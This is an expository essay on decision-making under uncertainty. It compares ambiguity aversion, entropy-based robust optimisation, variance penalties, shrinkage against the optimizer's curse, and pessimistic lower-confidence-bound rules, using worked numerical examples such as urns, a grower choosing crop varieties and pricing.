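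Later experiments found a weaker link between being neutral towards ambiguity and reducing compound risks. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, most participants who were neutral towards ambiguity failed to reduce compound risks, and almost a quarter of the participants who did reduce them were not neutral. All of this last group were among the more quantitatively skilled participants, so a dislike of unknown odds is not always an arithmetic mistake. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), which tested policy makers as well as students, found a much stronger link when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective than when it had known odds.

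### From behaviour to advice

Even if everyone disliked unknown odds, that would not show that the dislike improves decisions, because people make systematic errors. Some of Halevy's results look like error. In the $20 round, 40% of those who had taken an advanced mathematics course priced every urn at its expected value, compared with 6% of the others, although the groups were small.

Jabarian (2022) documents people choosing known risks over ambiguous ones even when the known risks are objectively worse for them. As an illustration, suppose a prize goes to anyone who draws two balls of the same colour from a two-colour urn, replacing the first ball before drawing the second. If the urn is half red, the chance of winning is one half. If the share of red balls is an unknown q, the chance is q² + (1 − q)², which is never less than one half. The unknown urn is therefore at least as good whatever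 it contains, so neither maxmin nor the smooth model can justify preferring the half-and-half urn.

People may also apply a sensible rule outside the setting that justifies it. If someone must back the same colour for two draws from the same urn, with replacement, the chance of losing both bets is 25% with the half-and-half urn and 50% with the all-or-nothing urn. The average winnings are equal, so a risk-averse person should prefer the half-and-half urn. Halevy suggests that people who often face such bundles of linked risks may apply the same rule to a single draw, where it has no such justification. On this account, ordinary risk aversion justifies the preference in the bundled case, as it did for the owner of 100 buildings, so no extra penalty is needed.

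The behaviour doesn't count in favour of expected utility either. A skilled minority that reduces compound lotteries and still dislikes unknown odds may have a considered preference that Savage's axioms exclude. Whether that preference is reasonable depends on its consequences, especially when people can learn something before they choose.

### Paying to avoid free information

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational means accepting behaviour most economists would call absurd. Their main examples are refusing free information and letting irrelevant past costs affect a decision.

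The urn with 30 black balls and 60 red or yellow ones shows how information can become unwelcome. Suppose each winning bet pays £10 and a maxmin decision-maker considers every mixture of red and yellow possible. A bet on red or yellow has an expected value of £6.67 whatever the mixture. A bet on black or yellow could have an expected value as low as £3.33, so the person bets on red or yellow.

Now suppose someone will reveal, before the choice, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between black and red. The chance of black is then at least one third, but the chance of red could be zero, so the person switches to black. Across both cases, this amounts to a bet on black-or-yellow, which the person valued at only £3.33 beforehand. Someone who foresees the switch would pay up to £3.33 not to be told.

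A penalty on parameter variance creates the same problem. Take someone who treats all 61 possible mixtures as equally likely, uses λ = 0.5, and would receive £10.01 instead of £10 if black wins. Red-or-yellow scores £6.67 with no deduction. Black-or-yellow has almost the same mean, but its parameter variance of 3.83 lowers its score to £5.71. After the news that the ball isn't yellow, black and red are equally likely and their payoffs have almost identical parameter variance, so this person chooses black for the extra penny. They would pay about 95p to avoid the information. An expected-value maximiser would take the extra penny before or after the news and would never pay to avoid it.

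### Keeping two properties out of three

Siniscalchi's reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, presents such behaviour as the downside of a trade-off. No theory of choice can fully combine three properties: allowing every attitude to ambiguity; dynamic consistency, which means that people later want to carry out the plan they made earlier; and consequentialism, which means that they consider only what can still happen and ignore past costs and missed payoffs.

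Siniscalchi would give up dynamic consistency and let people plan around their own future choices. The person in the example pays to commit to the original plan, rather than to avoid knowledge itself, because learning the colour also means choosing later, with changed preferences. If people could commit to any plan, free information would never hurt, because they could commit to ignoring it.

A modified version of the example shows both effects. One bet pays £10 on black or yellow, and the other pays £10 on red alone. Without information, the maxmin person takes black-or-yellow, worth £3.33. With information and the ability to commit, the person can plan to back red if the ball isn't yellow and take the winning bet if it is, which is worth £6.67. Without commitment, the person will switch to black, which brings the value back to £3.33 and cancels the gain from the information.

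Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that commitment should matter here. They argue that a smoker who flushes away cigarettes is fighting a physical urge, whereas a person who foresees that their decision model will lead to a bad choice can change the model. Siniscalchi answers that the relevant preferences are those that survive reflection, and that a person who has reconsidered and kept them has nothing to be embarrassed about. This is a good defence of someone who really has such preferences, but a much weaker one of an analyst who adopts a variance penalty to make better decisions, because the analyst can choose another method.

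The other approaches have drawbacks too. The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep people to their original plans by letting those plans affect how they update. This leads to the problem with past costs. In the urn example, suppose the person can first pay £3 to improve the payoff on yellow. Someone who paid would back red on learning that the ball isn't yellow, but the same person would back black if a higher price had deterred the investment. Siniscalchi sees nothing illogical in this but shares some of the critics' unease. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict the sets of distributions that people may hold, which rules out some of the attitudes the theory was meant to allow.

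In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) accepts the critics' claim that existing theories fail to justify Ellsberg's choices as rational. Nehring argues that a rational person facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices, which may legitimately vary with the context, rather than avoid ambiguity for its own sake. On this view, the case for a penalty rests on protection against error rather than on taste.

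### Planning before the data or choosing after

Statisticians who judge options by the worst prior in a set face the same conflict, as Lim's policy example showed. In *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) compare making a plan before seeing the data with choosing afterwards. Their policy maker wants to minimise the largest expected regret, but the data cannot settle whether the policy works, even in large samples. The two approaches generally lead to different decisions, and either can lead to treating only a random share of the population.

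A simplified case shows how choosing a plan before a study can differ from choosing after seeing its result. Suppose a policy's effect in a trial population is +1 or −1, equally likely, and its effect in the target population may differ from that by up to 2. A study identifies the sign of the trial effect correctly 75% of the time. Judged in advance, the best plan is to adopt the policy for everyone if the study is favourable and for no one if it isn't, which has a largest expected regret of 0.75. After a favourable result, however, adopting the policy for everyone has a largest expected regret of 1.5, while adopting it for 75% of people has 1.125. A policy maker who waits for the result before choosing will therefore adopt it for only 75% of people. Judged in advance, that approach has a largest expected regret of 1.125, which is 50% more than the original plan's.

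The disagreement arises because a plan made in advance faces one worst case for all possible results, whereas someone who chooses afterwards imagines a new worst case for each result. According to Lim, choosing afterwards remains faithful to the original beliefs only if the set of priors expresses doubt solely about what the data cannot settle. The simplified case meets this condition because the prior fixes the odds of the two trial effects and leaves the target effect free within its range. Adding the belief that the target effect averages zero would break the condition. Updating would then bring back beliefs that the policy maker had ruled out, and with perfectly accurate data it would bring back all of them. Lim therefore treats planning in advance as the benchmark and recommends choosing afterwards only when the condition holds.

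Lim's theorem concerns sets of priors, but anyone who penalises parameter variance must also decide when to apply the penalty. In the urn example, someone who hears that the ball isn't yellow will stick with red if they apply the penalty to the whole plan, but will switch to black for a penny if they apply it afresh at that point.

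## The case for insuring against a wrong model

The robustness case for a variance penalty is that a posterior is only an approximation. Analysts write down priors in limited time and choose models partly because they can compute with them. The option with the highest expected payoff under the resulting posterior may do badly if that posterior is slightly wrong, so supporters of robustness recommend options that would still do well under similar distributions. Their argument does not depend on a dislike of unknown odds.

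Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this approach into economics from control engineering. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a decision-maker who fears that the data come from a distorted version of the model. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014), the statisticians Watson and Holmes apply the same thinking to any Bayesian posterior. They quote Savage's admission that an "aura of vagueness" surrounds many personal probabilities, and they stress that the harm from a wrong model depends on the decision. If someone fits a normal distribution to enough data from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the estimate of the mean will be fine, but the fitted model will give a 16% chance to negative values, which never occur.

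Watson and Holmes answer the orthodox advice to use a better model by arguing that analysts with very large datasets often use models they know to be wrong, because a better one would take too long to build or compute. Watson (2016), in *Investigations into the robustness of statistical decisions*, adds that misspecification violates the assumptions behind Savage's axioms, so it is unclear whether maximising expected utility is still the right rule.

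The oldest alternative is Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which picks the option with the best worst case over all parameter values. Watson and Holmes find it far too pessimistic because it ignores the evidence about which values are plausible. Their compromise lets an imaginary adversary replace the posterior, but only with a distribution close to it.

### From an adversary to a variance penalty

The usual measure of closeness is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a distorted distribution q and the original distribution p, it is the average of log(q/p) under q. It equals zero when the two match and grows as q puts more weight on outcomes that p makes unlikely.

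One way to restrain the adversary is to put a price κ on each unit of entropy. The value of an option with payoff Y is then

value = min over q of { E_q[Y] + κ × KL(q‖p) }

The adversary wants this total to be low, so a large distortion is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected payoff by more than it costs. To find the minimum, let Z be the average of exp(−Y/κ) under p, and let q* be the distribution proportional to p × exp(−Y/κ). Substituting q* into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every q,

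E_q[Y] + κ × KL(q‖p) = κ × KL(q‖q*) − κ log Z

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. The adversary's best choice is therefore q*, which shifts weight towards low payoffs, and the value is −κ log Z. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, give this result with utility in place of payoff. Writing λ for 1/κ and expanding in powers of λ gives

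value = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λY)] ≈ m − (λ/2) × V

where m and V are the mean and variance of Y under p. The penalised score is thus the approximate value of an option to someone who fears an adversary, and a high λ means that distortions are cheap. For normal distributions the formula is exact.

For a gamble that pays 6 or 16 with equal chances, with λ = 0.1 and therefore κ = 10, the adversary raises the chance of 6 from 50% to 73%, which lowers the mean from 11 to 8.69. This distortion has a relative entropy of 0.111. Multiplying that by κ gives a penalty of 1.11, which is added to the mean, so the gamble is worth 9.80. The variance formula gives 9.75.

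The score is higher than the distorted mean of 8.69 because the decision-maker adds back the cost of the distortion. With normal payoffs, the adversary lowers the mean by λV, and half of that is added back as entropy cost, leaving a penalty of λV/2. Watson and Holmes study the distorted mean itself and find that it initially worsens at a rate equal to the full variance as the distortion grows.

The other way to restrain the adversary is to set a fixed entropy budget ε. A small distortion of strength λ lowers the mean by about λV and uses about λ²V/2 of entropy. Setting the entropy equal to ε gives λ = √(2ε/V), so

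worst-case mean ≈ m − √(2ε) × standard deviation

For the same gamble with ε = 0.02, the deduction is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which leaves 10. The exact answer is 10.003, which the adversary reaches by raising the chance of 6 to about 60%.

Penalising the adversary for departing from the model can have very different effects from capping how far it can depart. Suppose the grower distrusts only the posteriors for the true averages. Under the penalty, at λ = 0.5, the adversary moves B's average down by one posterior standard deviation, from 8 to 6, but A's by three, from 10 to −8. Under a cap of ε, both averages move down by the same number of standard deviations. This is the lower-confidence-bound rule with k = √(2ε), and the grower switches to B once ε exceeds 0.125. A variance penalty with the same λ for every option therefore assumes that vague posteriors may be wrong by more standard deviations than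 precise ones. That may be reasonable for a variety the grower has never planted, but it needs an argument.

Watson and Holmes also give a reason for using relative entropy. Suppose an analyst distorts a posterior to allow for error and receives the data in two batches. Within a broad family of distance measures, only relative entropy guarantees the same answer whether the analyst processes the batches together or one after the other. A limitation is that the adversary can't assign probability to any outcome that the original distribution rules out, because the relative entropy would be infinite.

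Exponential utility produces the same exponential formula, so someone who fears that the predictive distribution is distorted will make the same choices as someone who trusts it but dislikes risk. Because the exact formula is equivalent to expected utility, it also avoids the reversal in the earlier coin-toss example.

### Distrusting the prior or the model

Hansen and Miao split the total entropy into one part for distorting the distribution over parameters and another for distorting the likelihood, the distribution of outcomes given the parameters. If the adversary can distort both at the same price, only the distortion of the predictive distribution matters, and the penalty falls on total variance. If the adversary must leave the likelihood alone, the value becomes

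−κ log E[ exp(−E[Y | θ]/κ) ]

and the penalty falls on parameter variance. This is the smooth model of ambiguity aversion with an exponential φ, so this version also has that model's problems with free information. The two penalties can rank the grower's varieties differently, so wanting a robust decision does not settle which to plant. The answer depends on what the grower distrusts.

Even specialists have confused doubt about the model with doubt about the prior. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2023) note that other theorists used their 2001 work on misspecified models to motivate a set of axioms. Hansen and Sargent treat parameters as the unknown states, and on that reading the axioms express doubt about the prior.

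Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give each kind of distortion its own budget, ε for the posterior and δ for the likelihood. Their results are for costs. For payoffs, with relative entropy as the measure and small budgets, they become

worst-case mean ≈ m − √(2ε) × SD(E[Y | θ]) − √(2δ) × E[SD(Y | θ)]

The first deduction depends on posterior sensitivity, which is how much an option's expected payoff varies across the posterior. This deduction can be small even when the parameters are very uncertain, if they hardly affect the expected payoff, and it vanishes as data pin the parameters down. The second depends on likelihood sensitivity, which is the average standard deviation of the noise, and it normally remains however much data arrive.

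If k is √(2ε) and j is √(2δ), the grower's variety A scores 10 − 6k − 8j and variety B scores 8 − 2k − 12j. When the two budgets are equal, both varieties lose 14k and A stays ahead by 2. B can win only if the grower distrusts the posterior much more than the likelihood.

If a grower runs every trial of B in one season, and seasons shift the profit on every plot by a common amount with variance 9, a model that ignores this shift will understate the uncertainty. It gives B's long-run average a posterior variance of 4, whereas a correct analysis would give 9.8. With 128 plots in that season, the model's figure would be 1.1 and the correct figure 7.9. A penalty on parameter variance would shrink by almost three-quarters while most of the real uncertainty remained. Such a penalty can guard against a wrong prior, because the prior matters most when data are scarce, which is also when the penalty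 is largest. It protects poorly against a wrong model form, because it uses a variance calculated from the faulty model.

A likelihood penalty does better here, though it is crude. With δ at 0.031, the grower would deduct 3 from B, which is one standard deviation of the season effect, however many plots there were. But with the same δ, the grower would deduct only 2 from A because A's profits are less noisy, even if the weather affects both varieties equally. And if the model had no noise, the deduction would be zero, however badly the model fitted.

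Gotoh and colleagues apply their method to a firm setting a price p. Demand is normal with mean a + bp and a known standard deviation of 3, and the firm's posterior for a and b is normal with means 5 and −0.5. A firm that trusts its posterior charges $5 and expects revenue of $12.50. Posterior sensitivity is proportional to p times the standard deviation of a + bp, and likelihood sensitivity is proportional to 3p. Both fall when the price falls, so a robust firm charges less. Cutting the price from $5 to $4 lowers expected revenue by 4%, to $12, but lowers likelihood sensitivity by 20% and posterior sensitivity by about a third. The firm gives up little revenue for a little robustness in this case because revenue changes slowly near its maximum.

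The researchers examined this trade-off for posterior variances from zero to twice their baseline. At twice the baseline, robust pricing greatly reduced posterior sensitivity and lowered expected revenue only slightly. At a quarter of the baseline, it reduced posterior sensitivity less, but that sensitivity was already fairly low. The trade-off between revenue and likelihood sensitivity was the same at every variance, which they describe as a quirk of assuming that the noise is known.

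These results explain the method better than they support its use. The stated posterior standard deviation for b is 2.5, which implies a 42% chance that demand rises with price, so the absolute sensitivities are a poor guide to real pricing. The trade-offs also come from the assumed model rather than from simulations of customers who behave differently, so the experiment cannot show that the robust price earns more when the model is wrong.

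### Bayesian risk optimisation

Wu and colleagues treat their parameter-variance penalty as one case of a wider framework called Bayesian risk optimisation. In this framework, the analyst applies a risk measure to the posterior distribution of each option's expected cost. The measure can be the mean, the mean plus w times the variance, a high percentile, or the average of the costs beyond that percentile. Cakmak, Wu and Zhou (2020), in *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, describe the framework as ranging from the posterior mean to the worst case.

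Wu and colleagues prove that all four versions are consistent if the true distribution belongs to the assumed family and some technical conditions hold. This means that as data accumulate, each option's score approaches its true expected cost, and the options the method selects approach the best ones.

They also find how the error behaves along the way. Let H be an option's true expected cost. With n observations, the mean-variance version satisfies

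√n × (posterior mean + w × posterior variance − H) → Normal(0, σ²)

The limiting variance σ² is large when the expected cost is sensitive to the parameters or when each observation gives little information about them. The limit doesn't depend on w, because the penalty shrinks as 1/n while the estimation error shrinks only as 1/√n. For the percentile version, the limit is centred on a positive multiple of σ instead of zero, because the deduction stays in proportion to the error as n grows.

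If we ignore the prior for Variety B, 32 plots give an estimate with a standard error of 2.1, and the variance penalty at λ = 0.5 is 1.1. With 3,200 plots, the standard error is 0.21 and the penalty is 0.011. A deduction down to the fifth percentile would fall only from 3.5 to 0.35. A variance penalty with a fixed λ therefore gives protection that matters in small samples but soon becomes negligible as the sample grows.

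In large samples, a 95% confidence interval for an option's true expected payoff extends 1.96 posterior standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The penalty, λ/2 times the parameter variance, is therefore about 0.13λ times the square of the interval's half-width.

The robustness that Wu and colleagues see in the penalty applies only to sampling error within the assumed family of distributions. If the family is wrong, as in the season example, the interval is too narrow and so is the margin of safety. They also point out that the mean-variance version lacks monotonicity, so it can rank one option above another that is better whatever the parameters are. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) continues this line of work, using an inner risk measure for a decision under known parameters and an outer one for the risk of having to estimate them.

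### Sets of distributions built from a posterior

Bayesian distributionally robust optimisation uses a posterior but also protects against a wrong model form. In *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), Alexander Shapiro, Enlu Zhou and Yifan Lin put an entropy limit around the outcome distribution for each parameter value, find the worst case within each limit, and average those worst cases over the posterior. When the limit is small, the result is close to a weighted sum of the posterior mean and a standard deviation. Their method lets the outcome distributions vary (the δ budget) but keeps the posterior fixed (an ε budget of zero).

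*Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) defines two other sets, called Bayesian ambiguity sets. One contains every distribution within entropy ε of the posterior predictive distribution. In the grower's problem, this set gives a deduction of √(2ε) times the total predictive standard deviation. That standard deviation is 10 for A and 12.2 for B, so A ranks above B for every ε.

The other set contains every distribution whose entropy relative to the model, averaged over the posterior, is at most ε. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (2024) shows that this average has a minimum above zero, because no single distribution can match the model at every plausible parameter value. In the grower's problem, the minimum is the parameter variance divided by twice the noise variance, or 0.281 for A and 0.014 for B. If ε is below the minimum, the set is empty.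 Above it, the deduction is

√(2 × noise variance × ε − parameter variance)

At ε = 0.3, the grower would deduct 1.5 from A and 9.1 from B. With the same ε for both varieties, the deduction is smaller when the grower knows less about a variety's average, the opposite of what a parameter-variance penalty does. Measuring ε from each variety's own minimum removes this effect, but the deduction then depends only on noise. As data accumulate, the minimum falls to zero and the set becomes an entropy ball around the best-fitting member of the assumed family, so the grower keeps some protection against a wrong model form.

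### Choosing the size of the distortion

All these methods need a value for λ, ε or δ, and if a limit is arbitrary, so is the worst case within it. Supporters of robustness largely concede this. Wu and colleagues leave the choice of weight open, and Watson and Holmes write that calibrating relative entropy "remains an open problem".

A value of λ that suits one problem may not suit another, even for the same person. Suppose an investor splits a year into 250 daily decisions and uses the same λ for each. The noise penalties add up to the full-year penalty, but the penalties on parameter variance add up to only 1/250 of the yearly figure, because an unknown average return affects every day in the same direction. Hansen and Miao analyse this effect as the intervals become ever shorter. They see little reason to keep the penalty for distorting the prior fixed, and make it proportional to the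 length of the interval, which in this example means multiplying λ by 250 for the daily decisions.

Analysts often represent a posterior by a large number of random samples, and the adversary distorts it by giving more weight to the samples with low payoffs. To rule out absurd distortions, Watson and Holmes suggest considering them only up to the point where 1% of the samples carry 99% of the weight. This limit is very loose, since it lets the adversary move the mean by 4.7 standard deviations when the posterior is normal and the payoff is linear.

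The QuantEcon lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* explains that economists can also infer the parameter from asset prices, since investors who fear that their model is wrong demand more compensation for risk. But this estimate measures how cautious investors are, and they may be too cautious.

Bickel (2017), in *Departing from Bayesian inference toward minimaxity*, proposes a different scale, in which the decision-maker raises losses to a power Δ before averaging them over the posterior. Setting Δ = 1 gives the usual Bayesian rule, and the result approaches the minimax rule as Δ goes to infinity. Bickel suggests 2 as a moderate default because it is the harmonic mean of 1 and infinity. In a decision about whether to accept a hypothesis, this default treats a posterior probability of 95% as 81%. The default is convenient, but it doesn't reflect how wrong a particular model is likely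 to be. For any finite Δ, the method also approaches the ordinary Bayesian choice as the posterior concentrates on one parameter value.

A more useful approach is to report how large a distortion of the model would change the decision. Watson and Holmes illustrate the need for this with a 28-parameter model of a fictitious choice between publicly funding a vaccine and continuing to treat patients as they fall ill. Continuing with treatment had a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses were more variable and its worst outcomes were worse. Watson and Holmes suspected that small changes to the model could affect the choice because the expected losses were close.

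To compare two options, they apply the distortion to the difference between them. For the grower, the difference between the true averages of A and B has a posterior mean of 2 and a variance of 40, so the smallest distortion that makes the two equal has an entropy of 2²/(2 × 40) = 0.05. The earlier threshold of 0.125 was higher because it gave each variety its own worst case, whereas here a single distortion can lower A and raise B together. Watson and Holmes mention a proposal by the statistician Robert McCulloch to interpret entropy through coin tosses. On that scale, 0.05 is roughly the error of treating a coin as fair when it lands heads 65% of the time.

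An error of that size is plausible for a variety the grower has never planted. But other distributions just as close to the posterior make A look even better than the grower expects. If the grower's errors are equally likely to go either way, planting A still earns more on average. A harmful distortion is enough to justify a penalty for a grower who wants a guarantee, but one who wants the highest average profit also needs a reason to think the estimate for A is too high.

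## The case for correcting over-optimistic choices among noisy estimates

An estimate that is right on average can still be too high once someone has chosen an option because of it. The highest of several noisy estimates is probably highest partly because of a favourable error, so the chosen option tends to do worse than expected. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and argued that decision analysts did not take it seriously enough. If such an error has raised the estimate for the grower's preferred variety, even someone who only wants the highest average profit should lower it.

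### How choosing inflates an estimate

Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30 such options the disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

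The same thing happens when the options differ. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, let i be the option with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. Since V_i is never below V_b, and V_b is right on average,

E[V_i] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_i]

The gap between the two ends is the expected disappointment. The gap between μ_b and E[μ_i] is the expected regret, so expected disappointment is always at least as large as expected regret.

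Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The simulation contained an error, and their 2007 correction gives much larger disappointments for options with unequal true values.

| Separation between neighbouring options | Disappointment first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
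| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, even though no choice can then be a mistake. At a separation of 1, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average but falls short of the best option by only about 0.3. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman distinguishes the decision from its forecast, since the optimizer may choose well but the forecast is too optimistic. He gives the example of a decision tree with a choice between two options on every branch. If the two are equally good and each estimate has an error of 1, picking the higher one overstates the value of every branch by 0.56 on average. Averaging over many branches doesn't remove this bias because it is upward on all of them.

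The tendency of the chosen option to turn out worse than estimated is, by itself, a weak argument for a variance penalty. The penalty can improve decisions only when some estimates are noisier than others. If all the estimates are equally noisy, it lowers each one by the same amount and leaves the choice unchanged.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die and range from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box with the highest label, 60, gets 45 coins instead of 50.

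A variance penalty would prevent this mistake. The dice errors have a variance of 66.5, so any λ above about 0.3 brings the score of the box marked 60 below 50. Shrinkage would prevent it too. The nine noisy labels have a variance of 71.5, and dice errors alone would produce 66.5 of that, which suggests that the boxes' true contents vary little. The estimate for each box should therefore give a weight of 7% to its own label and 93% to the average label, 48.6. This lowers the estimate for the box marked 60 to 49.4, which is also below 50.

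### Shrinking or penalising

Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates and ranking the options by posterior mean, which they call "disciplined skepticism". This method can rank options differently from a variance penalty, although the two may seem equivalent in the coin-box example.

Suppose the prior for every option is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. An estimate V with error variance s² then gives a posterior mean of V/(1 + s²). The table compares two estimates, then the same two with their signs reversed.

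| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Posterior mean | Penalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 − 0.5λ |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 − 0.125λ |
| −2 | 1 | −1.0 | −2 − 0.5λ |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 − 0.125λ |

When the estimates are positive, shrinkage and a penalty with λ above 1.33 both rank the precise option first. When the estimates are negative, shrinkage ranks the noisy option first because its poor result is more likely to be bad luck. A penalty on the raw estimates still ranks the precise option first, whatever λ is, and someone who follows it gives up 0.2 on average.

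The rules disagree because shrinkage can raise an estimate, as it did for the grower's variety B, while a penalty can only lower it. To reproduce the four posterior means in the table, λ would have to be 2, 2.4, −2 and −2.4. A penalty with one positive λ can approximate shrinkage when all the serious contenders look better than average, as they often do when someone picks the best of a long list. It corrects in the wrong direction when every option looks poor.

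If the prior and the error model are correct, shrinkage also removes the disappointment completely. Smith and Winkler attribute this to "proper conditioning". A posterior mean is right on average given all the estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates, so choosing the highest posterior mean introduces no bias. Raw estimates don't have this property because they are right on average given the true value, which the decision-maker doesn't know.

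For example, suppose three options have true values drawn from this prior and estimates with an error of 1. The highest raw estimate averages 1.20, but the true value of that option averages only 0.60, the same as the highest posterior mean. Both methods pick the same option here because the errors are equal, but only the posterior mean forecasts its value accurately. A further penalty would make the forecast too low, and it could also lead to a worse choice if the posterior variances differed.

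Shrinkage needs a prior, and another reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that it isn't obvious which one to use. A hierarchical model partly addresses this by estimating the prior from the options themselves, as in the calculation with the nine noisy boxes. Gelman points out that both Smith and Winkler's paper and a 2007 paper by Rogard, Lu and Gelman use such models. Hierarchical models work best with many comparable options, so someone with two unrelated options and no defensible prior needs a different kind of argument.

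### A guarantee without a prior

Lower-confidence-bound rules come with a guarantee that holds for any true values. Suppose every estimate V_j lies within a known margin m_j of the truth, and the decision-maker picks the option i with the highest V_j − m_j. Then

μ_i ≥ V_i − m_i ≥ V_b − m_b ≥ μ_b − 2m_b

The first and last steps use the margins, and the middle step holds because option i has the highest score. The regret is therefore at most twice the margin of the best option, however noisy the other estimates are. Someone who picks the highest raw estimate can guarantee only that

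μ_i ≥ V_i − m_i ≥ V_b − m_i ≥ μ_b − m_b − m_i

This bound includes the margin of the chosen option, which could be very wide. If the best option has a margin of 1 and the others have margins of 8, the regret is at most 2 under the lower-confidence-bound rule but could reach 9 under the raw ranking. Xiao and colleagues describe the pessimist's inequality as folklore whose origin they could not trace.

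In practice the margins hold only with high probability, and they must be wider when there are more options so that all the margins are likely to hold at once. The inequality also compares guarantees, so the rule with the better guarantee may still do worse on average.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to decisions made in several steps, where each action affects the situation at the next step and the decision-maker can learn only from existing records. A policy here is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. They split a learned policy's expected shortfall from the best policy into three terms. One depends on the estimation errors along the learned policy's own path, another depends on the errors along the best policy's path, and the third is never positive if the learned policy always takes the action with the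 highest estimate.

In a one-step problem, the term for the learned policy's own path equals the disappointment from the optimizer's curse. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a set of actions that are all truly worth zero, one of which appears in the data only once. The highest estimate can then be far above zero. But no choice can cause a loss, because the actions are equally good, and the third term cancels the other two. The example therefore shows over-optimism, but not that it leads to a bad decision.

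Their method works backwards from the last step. For each situation and action, it estimates the total reward from then on and subtracts a margin wide enough that, with high probability, no adjusted estimate is too high. The term for the learned policy's path then can't be positive. What remains is at most

2 × the sum of the margins along the best policy's path, averaged over the situations it meets

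Sparse data about other actions no longer matter, even though the decision-maker doesn't know in advance which path is best.

When rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of known features, the margin is β times a standard deviation. Jin and colleagues show that this is the posterior standard deviation from a Bayesian regression, so their penalty applies to parameter uncertainty. But the proof only works if β is large. With 10 features, 10 steps, 1,000 recorded sequences and a 5% chance of error, β is about 390 times a constant the theorem leaves unspecified. They can lower β by using separate data for each step.

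They also prove that, for any method, there is some problem and dataset on which the expected shortfall is at least a constant fraction of the same sum of standard deviations, without the factor β. Their method is therefore optimal in this worst-case sense, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The theorem compares each shortfall with the uncertainty along the best policy's path, and Xiao and colleagues examine this comparison in the simpler one-step setting.

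### Penalising the variance of past results

If every option has the same number of trials, many standard confidence margins are the same for all of them. Hoeffding's inequality, for payoffs between 0 and 1, gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) after n trials, where δ is the chance of error. Subtracting it changes no rankings. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that also uses the sample variance, S². For payoffs, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

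true mean ≥ sample mean − √(2S² ln(2/δ)/n) − 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

This suggests ranking options by their sample mean minus k√(S²/n), where S² is the sample variance and n is the number of observations. S² measures outcome noise, while S²/n is the squared standard error of the mean. Sample variance penalisation is therefore a lower-confidence-bound rule, and it penalises noise only because noise makes the mean less reliable.

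The proof follows the same chain as before. With high probability, the chosen option is at least as good as its penalised score, apart from a small term. That score is at least as high as the best option's score, which is close to the best option's true mean if its results vary little. The regret is then at most

√(32 × variance of the best option × L/n) + 22L/(n − 1)

where L grows slowly with the number of options and the required confidence. If the best option has no variance, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Maurer and Pontil give an example in which someone who ranks options by raw averages cannot get a guarantee that shrinks faster than 1/√n.

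Their example compares a certain payoff of one half with a slightly worse gamble. Suppose the gamble pays 1 with probability 45% and otherwise nothing. After 100 trials, someone who compares raw averages will wrongly choose the gamble about 13% of the time. A penalty with k = 2.5 almost eliminates this mistake. But if the gamble pays 1 with probability 55%, it is the better option. Someone who compares raw averages will then wrongly reject it 18% of the time, and someone who applies the penalty will do so 93% of the time. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected regret is 0.008 without the penalty and 0.023 with it.

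Maurer and Pontil accept that the penalty does worse when the better options are more variable, but consider this a "somewhat unnatural situation". It seems natural for investors, who usually expect a higher return for taking more risk. Maurer and Pontil see more promise in the penalty where the noise comes from many small independent sources, because a good option's results should then cluster tightly around their average.

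They also ran a simulation with 500 options. Each option had a mean drawn at random between 0.25 and 0.75, and its results fell a fixed distance above or below that mean with equal probability. They drew the distance separately, between 0 and 0.25, so more variable options were no better or worse on average. Over 10,000 random problems, with 10 to 500 sampled results per option, choosing with the penalty at k = 2.5 consistently did slightly better than choosing by the raw averages.

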